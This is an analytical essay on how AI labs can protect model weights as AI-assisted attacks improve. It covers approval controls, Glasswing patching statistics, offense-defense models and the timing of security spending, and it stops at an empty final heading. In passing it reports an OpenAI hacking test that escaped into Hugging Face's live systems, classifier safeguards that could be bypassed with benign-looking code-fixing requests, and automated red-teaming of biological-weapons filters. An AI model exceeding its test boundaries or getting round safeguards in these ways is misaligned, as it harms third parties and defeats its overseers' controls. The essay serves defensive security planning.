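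Two-person approval loses value if an attacker can fool or hack both people in the same way. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of taking over any one employee's account, independently of the others. Needing two accounts lowers the chance to 1 percent, so the second person makes theft ten times less likely. If AI raises the chance per account to 30 percent, the attacker takes over both 9 percent of the time, and the second person makes theft only about three times less likely. A flaw in the approval software could also let an attacker bypass both people at once.

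People also approve things without thinking. Anthropic found that employees' reviews of commands from its coding agents seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Nearly all the commands were harmless, so employees had stopped being careful. Someone who approves access to model weights many times a week and never sees a malicious request could fall into the same habit, and reducing the number of requests would help more than giving them stricter instructions.

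Giving fewer people access to the model weights reduces the number of targets. If each person has a 1 percent chance of falling for a phishing campaign, it will almost certainly catch someone in a group of 500 and has about a 40 percent chance in a group of 50. If AI makes the messages three times as effective, the chance for 50 people rises to 78 percent, and the lab would have to cut the group to about 16 to bring it back to 40. AI agents can undo such cuts, because each agent that can read the weights is another account to steal, and labs are adding agents much faster than they could remove people.

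Isolation fails mainly through exceptions, because even an isolated system needs software updates, repairs and new data, and each of these gives attackers a way in. Isolation can also be misconfigured, as it was when Anthropic's models reached real companies during tests. Isolation that depends on software, such as the programs that separate customers on a cloud provider's machines, loses value as AI gets better at finding flaws in that software. Physically disconnecting a system avoids this problem, although an insider can still reconnect it.

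Running less code leaves fewer places for flaws, and a small program takes its owner less work to search thoroughly. But even old, carefully written code can contain flaws, as the OpenBSD flaw shows. A lab also has to keep its code small, which gets harder when AI agents can write thousands of lines in an afternoon.

The case for structural measures therefore rests mostly on reasoning. No lab has published a test of the same control against successive generations of AI. To run such a test, a lab could keep a frozen copy of part of its defences and attack it every six months with the best tools available. If the defences stopped 90 percent of attempts the first time and 70 percent the second, their half-life would be about 16 months. The lab would need many attempts to trust that figure, because with only 20 in each round, a rise from two successful attacks to six could easily be due to chance.

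## Can labs use the same AI to defend themselves?

A lab can use AI to find its own weaknesses before attackers do, and it can use its newest model before anyone outside the lab can. This is the best argument against expecting attackers to pull ahead. So far, though, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them, so a lab gains most where it can fix flaws itself, mainly in its own code.

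### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that the owners of important software could find and fix flaws in it before attackers had an equally good model. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The programme soon had about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more, many of which supply critical services such as power, water and healthcare.

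Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their first month. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*).

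Those hundreds of fixes did not remove all of Firefox's exploitable flaws. About five months later, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 began building working attacks on every new version of the browser.

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models find there, and on 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
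| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Counting only serious flaws, they had patched 75 of 530, or 14 percent, by late May. Many reports are recent, so the share patched should rise as maintainers work through them.

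The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes, the number of entries listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026) repeated that figure two days later in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's total of 629 is probably the better estimate of patches, since it includes fixes that maintainers released without an advisory. Comparing either number with all 37,966 candidates is unfair to the maintainers, who haven't been told about most of those candidates.

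VulnCheck's figures on duplicates matter more for a lab. The ledger marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. If other people keep finding the same flaws, attackers can find them too, and every month a flaw goes unrepaired adds to the risk. However, VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, possibly because attackers still have easier ways in.

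The count of confirmed flaws should also be read with caution. Outside firms judged 94 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without that review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 such reports. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to decide on nine. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier objects to the lack of detail behind Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic correctly answers that publishing details before a patch exists would put users at risk, but withholding them leaves outsiders unable to check much.

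### From finding a flaw to removing it

A flaw remains dangerous until someone confirms it, writes a patch that doesn't break anything else, tests it, releases it and gets it installed on the machines that need protecting. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already sorting through large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

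An invented example shows why faster searching helps attackers more. Suppose a person needs 30 days to find a flaw and 14 days to write either an exploit or a patch. The defender then needs 10 days to test the patch and 30 to install it. If AI makes finding and writing a hundred times faster but testing and installation take as long as before, the attacker's total falls from 44 days to about 11 hours, while the defender's falls from 84 days to just over 40.

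AI can speed up testing too, but mistakes can cause serious problems. The October patches for PHP left a related flaw that reopened the same path of attack a month later. A lab that installs an untested patch across its training clusters could also halt its research, so it has a reason to wait even when the patch is ready.

Companies patch code faster when they own it. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for checking a company's code, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own software instead of waiting for volunteer maintainers. By November, Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). It's unclear how serious those issues were or how many remain,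 but fixing that many suggests that a lab can repair its own systems at a scale open-source projects can't match.

A lab can do better still by checking code before anyone uses it. If the lab removes a flaw before release, attackers never get a chance to exploit it, and no one has to wait for a patch to be installed. Anthropic reports that many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview this way. Anthropic also suggests using such models to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent whole classes of flaws, including overruns like the one in FreeBSD.

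### When more searching favours the defender

If both sides search harder for vulnerabilities, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds this pattern in simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, and calls it "offensive-then-defensive scaling", or "OD-scaling".

A simplified version for software goes like this. A program has N flaws. Attackers and defenders each find a share p of them, independently of each other, and the defenders fix everything they find. The number of flaws that attackers know and defenders have missed is then

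N × p × (1 − p)

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Share each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

When both sides search little, extra searching mostly finds flaws that nobody else has found, which gives attackers more to use. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, extra searching mostly leads attackers to flaws that defenders have already fixed. Defenders still need to find far more than half, because a single flaw may be enough for an attacker to get in. Even when each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, attackers have one usable flaw left on average.

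The result depends on defenders fixing what they find. If they fix only a share r of it, attackers can use

N × p × (1 − r × p)

flaws. This number starts to fall as p grows only if r is above one half. At the 12 percent that open-source maintainers have managed so far, attackers would end up with about 88 usable flaws out of 100, and more searching by both sides would only help the attackers. The 12 percent is a snapshot of a growing backlog, not a permanent rate, but it shows how far repair has to catch up before the second half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern can begin.

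The supply of flaws must also be limited for a defender to get ahead by fixing them. Old software that changes little comes close to this, and a defender who searches it thoroughly has fewer flaws to fix each year. But a lab's own software keeps growing. Suppose a lab has a million lines of code with one serious flaw per 10,000 lines, or 100 flaws. If AI agents add 200,000 lines of the same quality each month, they add 20 flaws a month, and the lab has to remove that many just to keep the total at 100.

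Whether fast-growing code undermines the case for AI-assisted defense depends on how many flaws reach working systems each month. If agents write four times as much code with half as many flaws per line, that number doubles. If a model then catches 90 percent of the flaws before release, the number falls to a fifth of its original level. Nobody has published such figures for a lab.

### Flaws as a queue

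*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models exposed flaws as a queue that new flaws keep joining. A flaw leaves the queue when a defender patches it or an attacker first exploits it. The attack surface is the number of flaws in the queue.

In their example without AI, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5. Attackers exploit flaws in proportion to how many are exposed, at a rate of 0.025 per flaw. Yun and colleagues then let AI multiply some of these rates by four:

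| | No AI | AI on both sides | AI for attackers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws per unit of time | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Patches defenders can make | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Average attack surface | 42.48% | 42.48% | 80.54% |
| Successful exploits per unit of time | 2.06 | 8.24 | 13.23 |

The percentages compare the queue with a fixed reference length. They don't mean that 42 percent of the software is exposed.

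In the model, when only attackers use AI, the attack surface nearly doubles and exploits rise more than sixfold. When both sides speed up equally, the attack surface stays the same size, but attackers succeed four times as often because everything happens four times as fast. A defender who tracked only the number of open flaws would miss this increase.

A short calculation explains most of this. In a stable queue, as many flaws leave as arrive. Without AI, five arrive and defenders patch 2.5, so attackers must exploit the other 2.5. At 0.025 exploits per flaw, the queue must hold 100 flaws. With AI on both sides, attackers exploit 10 flaws at a rate of 0.1 exploits per flaw, so the queue is again 100. If only attackers have AI, they exploit 17.5 and the queue grows to 175. These exploit rates are somewhat higher than the published ones, but the pattern is the same.

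The gloomy result for equal speed-up depends on the assumption that AI also makes flaws arrive four times as fast. If patching and exploitation speed up fourfold but only five flaws still arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch 10 in that time, twice what they need. The queue shrinks to about one flaw on average, and attackers succeed about 0.1 times per unit of time instead of 2.5. So whether AI-written code brings in more flaws matters as much to a lab as who has the better model.

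The example also starts with defenders who can patch only half the flaws that arrive. Yun and colleagues found that exploits in the model stay rare while defenders can patch flaws faster than they arrive, but become common soon after patching falls behind. Spending on repair therefore helps an organisation most when it is near that threshold.

Yun and colleagues chose the rates for illustration. The model treats all flaws as equally serious, and in this example a flaw's chance of being patched at any moment doesn't depend on how long it has waited. In real data on more than 4,000 flaws in 260 open-source projects, some patches took far longer than such a model predicts, so a few neglected flaws can stay open for a very long time. In simulations on the same data, a system that learned when to concentrate repair effort cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90 percent without a larger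 budget.

No published measurement yet shows whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more overall. To find out, researchers would need to know how often comparable organisations suffered break-ins before and after both sides adopted AI, but most attempts never become public. Tests of hacking skill can't replace that data. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews the main tests and warns that they do not estimate the risk of real attacks. Counts of flaws found and patched don't estimate it either, since a thousand repairs in programs nobody attacks may matter less than one in a login system.

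### What a lab can finish before the tools spread

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months on hacking tests. A lab with a model that can break into systems can use this time to attack its own systems and fix the weaknesses it finds before a comparable open model appears. It also gets some extra weeks because it has the model before release.

Anthropic's public roadmap shows what one well-funded lab got done in about that time:

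| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Moving about 150 engineers to close known security gaps | Most teams finished in about three months |
| A prototype of its main workflows under extreme security | April to September 2026 |
| An automated system for attacking its own safeguards | February to October 2026 |
| "A strong majority" of a long list of security improvements | Under way by May 2026, due in July 2027 |

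Anthropic's automated attack system shows AI doing defensive work well. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find ways past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It tested the system on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, and the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. The system took one or two days, while the outsiders took weeks or months. The tests covered filters on a model's answers, not the servers that hold the weights, but a lab could build a similar system for its network.

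The prototype of an isolated network took nearly six months. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company postponed the first stage from May to September because it needed the same people for more urgent repairs. A lab that uses its head start to close ordinary gaps has less time for longer-lasting changes.

In four to seven months, a lab can therefore search its own code for vulnerabilities, fix most of those it finds, remove unnecessary access and block unneeded connections. It probably can't move everyday research onto an isolated network in that time.

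Flaws in other people's software are harder to fix quickly. By long-standing convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days before publishing it. Organisations have taken 55 days to fix half of their known exploited flaws. If the maintainer uses all 90 days and users then patch at that rate, half the users are still exposed after 145 days. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to allow only 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. That could cut two months from the total, but if a maintainer misses the deadline, the flaw will become public before users have a patch. A lab can avoid waiting for an open-source maintainer by repairing its own copy of the program or no longer using it, but it usually depends on the supplier to fix a closed product.

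AI's advantage in searching code helps even less with staff and hardware. Fixing software doesn't protect an engineer from pressure by a foreign government. People still have to install cameras, replace network equipment and guard data centres, and the equipment has to be delivered. AI can watch for suspicious behaviour and plan the physical work, but an intruder can still get in through a bribed employee or a tampered server even if every software flaw has been fixed.

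Labs also have to use their head start again with every strong model. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and GPT-6 Astra, which completed harder attacks, appeared in September. If a lab needs seven months to fix the flaws one model finds and a better model arrives after five, it will still have old flaws to fix when the new model starts finding more.

### How much time a restricted release buys

Keeping a model from the public gives defenders less time than its maker may expect. In early June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, by the end of August, the Chinese company Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. Although Anthropic's prediction was about many companies, attackers need only one such model.

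Schneier thinks there was little to hold back. In the same blog post, he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's results suggest that it is, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The evidence is stronger that Mythos Preview was ahead at turning vulnerabilities into exploits. If Schneier is right about finding vulnerabilities, the restriction protected defenders mainly until attackers could catch up at developing exploits.

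A restriction on one model also does not cover the harness around it. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that hacking ability is a property of the whole system, so limiting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient. They want whoever builds and controls the harness to assess what the model and harness can do together. For a lab, the head start may therefore end before a better open model appears, if someone publishes a better harness for an old one.

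Restrictions on a model can also stop defenders from using it. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic believed the government acted because someone could bypass the safeguards by essentially asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders would also ask it to do. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards.

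In October, Anthropic widened access to its bug-hunting AI by merging Glasswing with a programme for vetted security professionals and setting up three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. More defenders can now search for vulnerabilities with strong models, but the specialists Todd cites still consider fixing them the bottleneck.

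### How a lab differs from an ordinary company

A leading lab can use its best model on its own systems with the safeguards off and without asking anyone's permission. This matters most during an attack. In July 2026, an OpenAI test of hacking ability went out of control and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Siddik reports that when Hugging Face's staff investigated, commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands and malicious code because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A lab can turn off those filters in its own model for its security team.

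A lab also has a narrower job than the Glasswing partners, since it doesn't have to make the whole internet safe. It can put the weights behind a small amount of code, search that code for vulnerabilities with every new model, and refuse to install anything that hasn't passed the search. In the queueing model's terms, a lab can keep arrivals low and repair capacity high for the few systems that touch the weights, even while the rest of its network falls behind.

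However, labs attract much stronger attackers than most companies do, and some of them don't have to wait for an open-weight release. A state may have built its own tools or found its own zero-days. A rival lab's model may be just as good, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview. The wait of four to seven months therefore applies mainly to criminals who depend on open-weight models.

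A lab also changes faster than most companies, and the AI agents it adds for defence can give attackers a way in. If a scanner can read all the lab's code and log into its servers to test them, a thief who gained control of it would have the same access.

A lab that searches for software flaws builds a list that is also worth stealing. On 2 November, Anthropic had about 4,500 reported flaws in open-source software with no known patch, and roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody outside the company had reviewed or received. Some are duplicates or mistakes, but a thief with the list could start writing exploits without searching for flaws first, including exploits for programs that other labs use. A lab should guard such a list almost as carefully as its model weights, and each flaw it helps to fix makes the list less valuable to a thief.

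A lab's head start over attackers depends on keeping its newest model's weights secure. An attacker who steals them can use the model to search for flaws that the lab hasn't yet fixed.

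## How should a lab time its security spending when the required level keeps rising?

A lab should start security measures that are long-lasting but slow to put in place well before it needs them. It should wait as long as it safely can to buy measures that lose value quickly, and set aside money to renew them. Both rules come from comparing the yearly cost of having a measure with the expected cost of a year without it. A lab can estimate the first fairly well but the second only roughly, so the comparison is more useful for ranking measures than for setting a total budget.

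### The Gordon–Loeb model

Research on security budgets usually starts from a model that the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. A company has information that a thief will obtain with probability v unless the company spends more on security. A theft costs the company L. Spending z lowers the probability of theft to S(z, v), and the company chooses z to maximise

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

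The net benefit of security spending is the expected loss it avoids minus the money spent. The company should stop when another dollar would avoid less than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. For the two broad types of function they used to relate spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, about 37 percent, of the loss expected without that spending.

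A simple version of S shows where the 37 percent comes from. Suppose that

S = v × e^(−kz)

where k measures how much protection a dollar buys. The best spending is then ln(kvL) / k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x) / x, where x stands for kvL. The share peaks at 1/e, when x equals e. If x is 1 or less, security buys so little that the company should spend nothing.

In an invented example, a lab has a 20 percent chance of having its model weights stolen, and the weights are worth $1 billion to it, so its expected loss is $200 million. Every $50 million it spends on security cuts the remaining chance of theft by 63 percent. The total of spending and expected loss is lowest with a budget of $69 million, or 35 percent of the original expected loss, which lowers the chance of theft to 5 percent.

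If attackers improve and the same cut takes $100 million, the best budget is still $69 million, but the chance of theft rises to 10 percent. In this model, the extra risk is acceptable because avoiding it would cost more than it saves. A lab that has promised to meet a fixed security level can't accept that risk. Keeping the chance at 5 percent would cost it $139 million, or 69 percent of the expected loss, so the 37 percent ceiling does not limit the cost of meeting a standard.

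The ceiling also depends on whose losses count. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm if someone compromises their systems. If a theft would cost the lab $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, counting everyone's losses raises the ceiling tenfold.

Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, in which the company spends once and the attacker neither improves nor reacts. Later researchers have relaxed both assumptions.

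### Attackers who react to spending

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs the gain from a theft against its cost. It finds that the Gordon–Loeb budget is generally too low, and that a defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss. The best budget can drop from almost that much to nothing after a small change in how vulnerable the system is.

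The jumps make sense if thieves attack only when they expect to profit. Suppose a criminal group needs at least a 5 percent chance of success to break even. Cutting the chance from 12 percent to 6 blocks some thefts but doesn't deter the group. Cutting it from 6 percent to just under 5 does. If the lab can't afford to get below 5 percent, it may do better to spend much less.

Deterrence can therefore disappear suddenly. If the weights become more valuable or attempts get cheaper, a lab that spent just enough to get below 5 percent becomes a worthwhile target again.

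*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) separates spending on finding flaws before an attack from spending on repair afterwards. The defender sets both budgets first, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in. Depending on the costs, the defender's best choice is to fund both, one or neither. Faster repair can shorten a break-in without making it less likely. This helps a lab if a thief is using stolen access or still copying the weights slowly through a narrow connection, but not once the thief has a full copy.

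The same paper calculates how long it takes to find and fix everything. Suppose a system has N possible attacks, testers have at least a chance ε of finding each remaining one in every round, and all repairs work and last. To be sure with probability 1 − q that no attack remains, the defender needs at most

ln(N / q) / ε

rounds, rounded up. With 10,000 possible attacks, a 5 percent chance of finding each one in a weekly round, and 99 percent certainty, this comes to 277 weeks, or more than five years. Doubling the chance of discovery halves the time. Majumdar and Chavan had attacks such as malicious prompts in mind, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of attack.

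If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, a lab may eventually block each one and still always be exposed to some attack. A lab that keeps adding servers and code therefore can't plan for a date when its security will be finished, so it needs a yearly security budget as well as a list of projects.

That budget has to grow faster than the lab's use of AI, according to *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026). In its model of a firm that deploys AI, the best defence spending per unit of AI deployed is

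√(λθ) − 1

where θ is the AI's capability and λ is the size of the loss from a breach. If λθ is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing. If λθ is 4 and both the capability and the loss then double, spending per unit rises from 1 to 3. A firm that also deploys three times as much AI would need nine times the original budget. The formula depends on the model's assumptions about how spending reduces breaches, so its direction is more useful than its exact numbers.

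Attackers may also react by investing in AI. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers' AI as both making every break-in easier and weakening the defences a company has already bought. Because of the second effect, attackers gain more from AI when a company has more defences to weaken. A lab can't assume that a security measure will lose value at a constant rate, especially if many companies use the same product and attackers can reuse whatever defeats it.

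### What a measure costs per year

Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) extend the Gordon–Loeb model over many years in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*. Their results depend on how fast security assets lose value and what return the company requires on its money. They find that a year of protection costs less than the original model implies, because that model in effect writes off each purchase within its single period, while most real measures keep some value. An efficient company therefore buys more protection than that model implies.

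In standard capital theory, the yearly cost of keeping a measure at full strength is

P × (r + δ)

where P is its price, r is the discount rate (the return the money could have earned elsewhere) and δ is the depreciation rate. The owner gives up rP in returns and spends δP on restoring what has worn away. For steady decay, δ is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life in years. With r at 10 percent, the costs are:

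| How fast the measure loses value | δ | Yearly cost per $1 of price |
|---|---|---|
| Half every six months | 1.39 | $1.49 |
| Half every year | 0.69 | $0.79 |
| Half every two years | 0.35 | $0.45 |
| 5 percent a year | 0.05 | $0.15 |

A measure that halves in value every year therefore has to provide about five times as much protection per dollar of purchase price as one that loses 5 percent a year to be an equally good buy. These rates are illustrative, but large errors in them would not change the ranking. If the first measure took two years to halve in value, it would still cost three times as much per year as the second.

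Some security measures are easily worth taking even though they wear out fast. Installing an urgent patch, for example, costs very little for the protection it provides. Comparing how long measures last matters when a lab is choosing between two expensive projects, such as a large intrusion detection system and a physically separate network.

Slow measures lose part of their advantage because the lab pays for them before they work. If a lab pays three years ahead, a 10 percent discount rate raises the effective price by 35 percent. The yearly cost of the measure that loses 5 percent of its value a year then rises from $0.15 to $0.20. That is still about a quarter of the yearly cost of the measure whose value halves every year.

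A security measure can also become useless when the lab replaces the equipment it is built into. Security features in an AI chip may resist attackers for decades, but the lab will replace the chip long before that. If it uses the chip for four years, the features cost about $0.30 a year for every dollar the lab spends on them.

Falling prices add to the cost of buying early. If a measure gets cheaper at a rate g, the lab pays

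P × (r + δ + g)

because it could have bought the same thing for less by waiting. An AI tool for finding flaws might halve in both value and price every year. Owning it would then cost $1.49 per dollar of price at a yearly rate, almost twice as much as if the price stayed the same. A lab should rent such a tool by the month and avoid a three-year contract.

### What attackers can do when a project is finished

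A security measure has to stop the attackers who exist when it starts working, not those who existed when the lab approved it. The lead time is the time between approval and when the measure starts working. A time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a lead time of T months.

Suppose a lab needs 18 months to move its weights onto an isolated network. If the time horizon doubles every 8 months, as AISI estimates it has since early 2023, it will grow about 4.8-fold during the project. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates it has since late 2024, it will grow about 14-fold.

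Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months on hacking tests. So at the faster rate, when the project finishes, anyone could download a model with roughly five to eight times the horizon of today's best closed models. The table gives the same calculation for other lead times, with the horizon of today's best closed models set to 1.

| Lead time | Best closed models, doubling every 8 months | Best closed models, doubling every 4.7 months | Best open models, doubling every 4.7 months |
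|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| 18 months | 4.8 | 14 | 5 to 8 |
| 36 months | 23 | about 200 | 70 to 110 |

These figures assume that a past trend continues, which it may not. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the time horizon for software tasks grows in proportion to growth in computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve that of the horizon. If the same held for hacking, the doubling time would rise from 4.7 months to 9.4, and the horizon would grow 3.8-fold in 18 months instead of 14-fold.

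Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues expect the slowdown to begin around 2028. In their forecast, it delays AI with a 50% success rate on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. The slowdown would do little to help a lab that starts an 18-month project now, but would help more with a three-year project. They assume that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more computing power. If that is wrong, the length of tasks AI can complete could grow faster than the trend. Models released since April 2026 are already ahead of the trend.

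RAND grades attackers on more than skill, so a longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into a higher grade. A lab planning for 2028 can use the calculation to judge how much to distrust this year's test results, but not to determine which security level it will need.

To plan for the completion date, a lab can test a design against attackers stronger than today's. RAND's SL3 list already includes testing by an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code. The lab could also give the testers a password, as if they had stolen it, or assume that one layer of defence has failed. If the testers use AI, a larger token budget also makes them stronger. AISI got a sevenfold longer horizon this way, as much growth as 13 months would bring at the faster rate, though extra tokens don't give a model every skill its successors will have.

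### Which measures take longest

The fullest list of slow measures comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data centre companies. This first draft covers only requirements that labs have to plan years ahead:

| Area | What the draft requires | When the lab has to decide |
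|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Windowless enclosures with radio shielding and double-door entrances | Before construction |
| AI chips | Chips that keep their host computer out of protected memory, encrypt traffic between chips and detect tampering | Before the chip maker finalises the design |
| Networks | No outside connections, with each weight store inside a single building | Before the lab commits to training across several sites |
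| Staff | Five grades of vetting, and two people with the highest grade in protected areas at all times | Before it needs to fill those posts |
| Suppliers | Inspections, second suppliers where possible, and security terms that also bind subcontractors | Before signing contracts |

Secure chips are the clearest example of a security measure that no lab can buy at the last minute. Building security features into the silicon takes years, so labs have to state their needs while the chip maker is still designing the chip. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the host computer's processor for memory isolation. A lab that discovers in 2028 that it needs better isolation will have to wait for another generation of chips.

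The network rules could change how a lab trains its models. A hardware limit keeps the outgoing connection too slow for stealing the weights, so the lab has to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. A lab that plans to train one model across several data centres should determine whether it can do so under these rules before it builds the data centres.

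Staff vetting is slow to set up, and its results go out of date. Under the draft, a lab has to rescreen people in the least sensitive jobs every 18 months and those in the most sensitive jobs every 13 months, so it needs a permanent organisation to do the vetting.

The draft gives no lead time or price for any requirement, so a lab has to get those figures from builders and suppliers. It also leaves important questions open, such as whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. A lab that builds to this version may have to rebuild if the requirements change.

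A lab can limit that risk by starting small. Nevo recommends building pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch, before spending tens of billions of dollars on full-scale ones. A pilot can reveal design mistakes, train staff, and hold a model whose dangers are discovered only after training. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* likewise recommends developing a security standard for AI data centres in phases, starting with current best practice.

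### Preparing without switching everything on

The strictest measures slow research, so a lab may not want them until it has a model that justifies them. The SL5 Task Force therefore separates preparing the measures from activating them. It wants labs to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and then able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the activation target as three to six months. Nevo also argues for developing the tools early without necessarily using them all, because development alone doesn't slow AI progress.

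Preparing early shortens the time a lab needs to reach SL5 once it decides to do so. Suppose an unprepared lab needs 36 months and a prepared one needs six. At the faster rate, attackers' time horizon grows about 200-fold in 36 months, but only 2.4-fold in six.

The value of preparing depends on how likely the lab is to need SL5. Suppose that lacking SL5 when it is needed adds 10 percentage points to the lab's annual chance of losing weights worth $2 billion. An unprepared lab is exposed for 30 months longer than a prepared one, which adds a 23 percent chance of theft, or an expected loss of about $460 million. If preparation costs $100 million, it is worthwhile when the lab puts its chance of needing SL5 above about 22 percent.

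A hundred million dollars might cover design work, talks with chip makers and a small pilot, but it would not cover Nevo's full-scale facilities. At tens of billions of dollars, preparation would cost more than the $2 billion it could save, even if the lab were certain to need it, unless that figure were raised to include much larger losses to the public.

### How early to start

A lab rarely knows exactly when it will need a security measure or how long the work will take, so it has to weigh the cost of finishing early against the cost of finishing late. Suppose a building upgrade costs $100 million, loses 5 percent of its value a year, and would cut the yearly chance of losing model weights worth $2 billion by 10 percentage points. Finishing a month too early costs the lab about $1.3 million, while finishing a month too late costs about $16.7 million in expected losses.

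Shops face the same kind of choice when they decide how much stock to order, and the same rule applies. The lab should start early enough that

chance of being late = cost of early month / (cost of early month + cost of late month)

For the building upgrade, the lab can accept a 7 percent chance of being late. For a measure that has the same price and benefit but loses half its value every year, being a month too early costs $6.6 million, and the lab can accept a 28 percent chance of being late. Lasting measures should therefore start earlier than short-lived ones, even when both take equally long to complete.

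A lab should therefore plan for a long delay rather than rely on the builder's best estimate. Suppose the builder expects to take 18 months, but one such project in ten takes more than 30. Starting 30 months ahead still leaves a 10 percent chance of being late, which is slightly too high for the building upgrade.

RAND generally recommends putting one security level properly in place before starting on the next, because costs rise steeply. It makes an exception for labs that have to climb several levels within a few years. They should pick out the higher-level measures that can't be done quickly and begin them while they finish the lower levels. The order of spending then looks like this:

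| Kind of measure | Example | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and lasting | Removing access that nobody needs | Now |
| Slow and lasting | A shielded building | Early, with a pilot first |
| Slow but tied to equipment | Security features in chips | Before the lab orders that generation |
| Quick but short-lived | Rules for detecting new malware | Shortly before the lab needs them, then renew |

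Some security measures should come early because they speed up the rest. Many of RAND's experts independently stressed the importance of modern, well-built security infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control its systems and put other measures in place more effectively. For example, a lab can't quickly isolate its model weights if it doesn't know where all the copies are.

This schedule is limited only by money, but skilled people may be scarcer, as Anthropic found when urgent repairs delayed its isolated network. Urgent work will keep displacing slow projects as long as attackers keep improving. A lab can protect those projects by giving them their own staff, though repairs will then be somewhat slower.

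### The case for waiting

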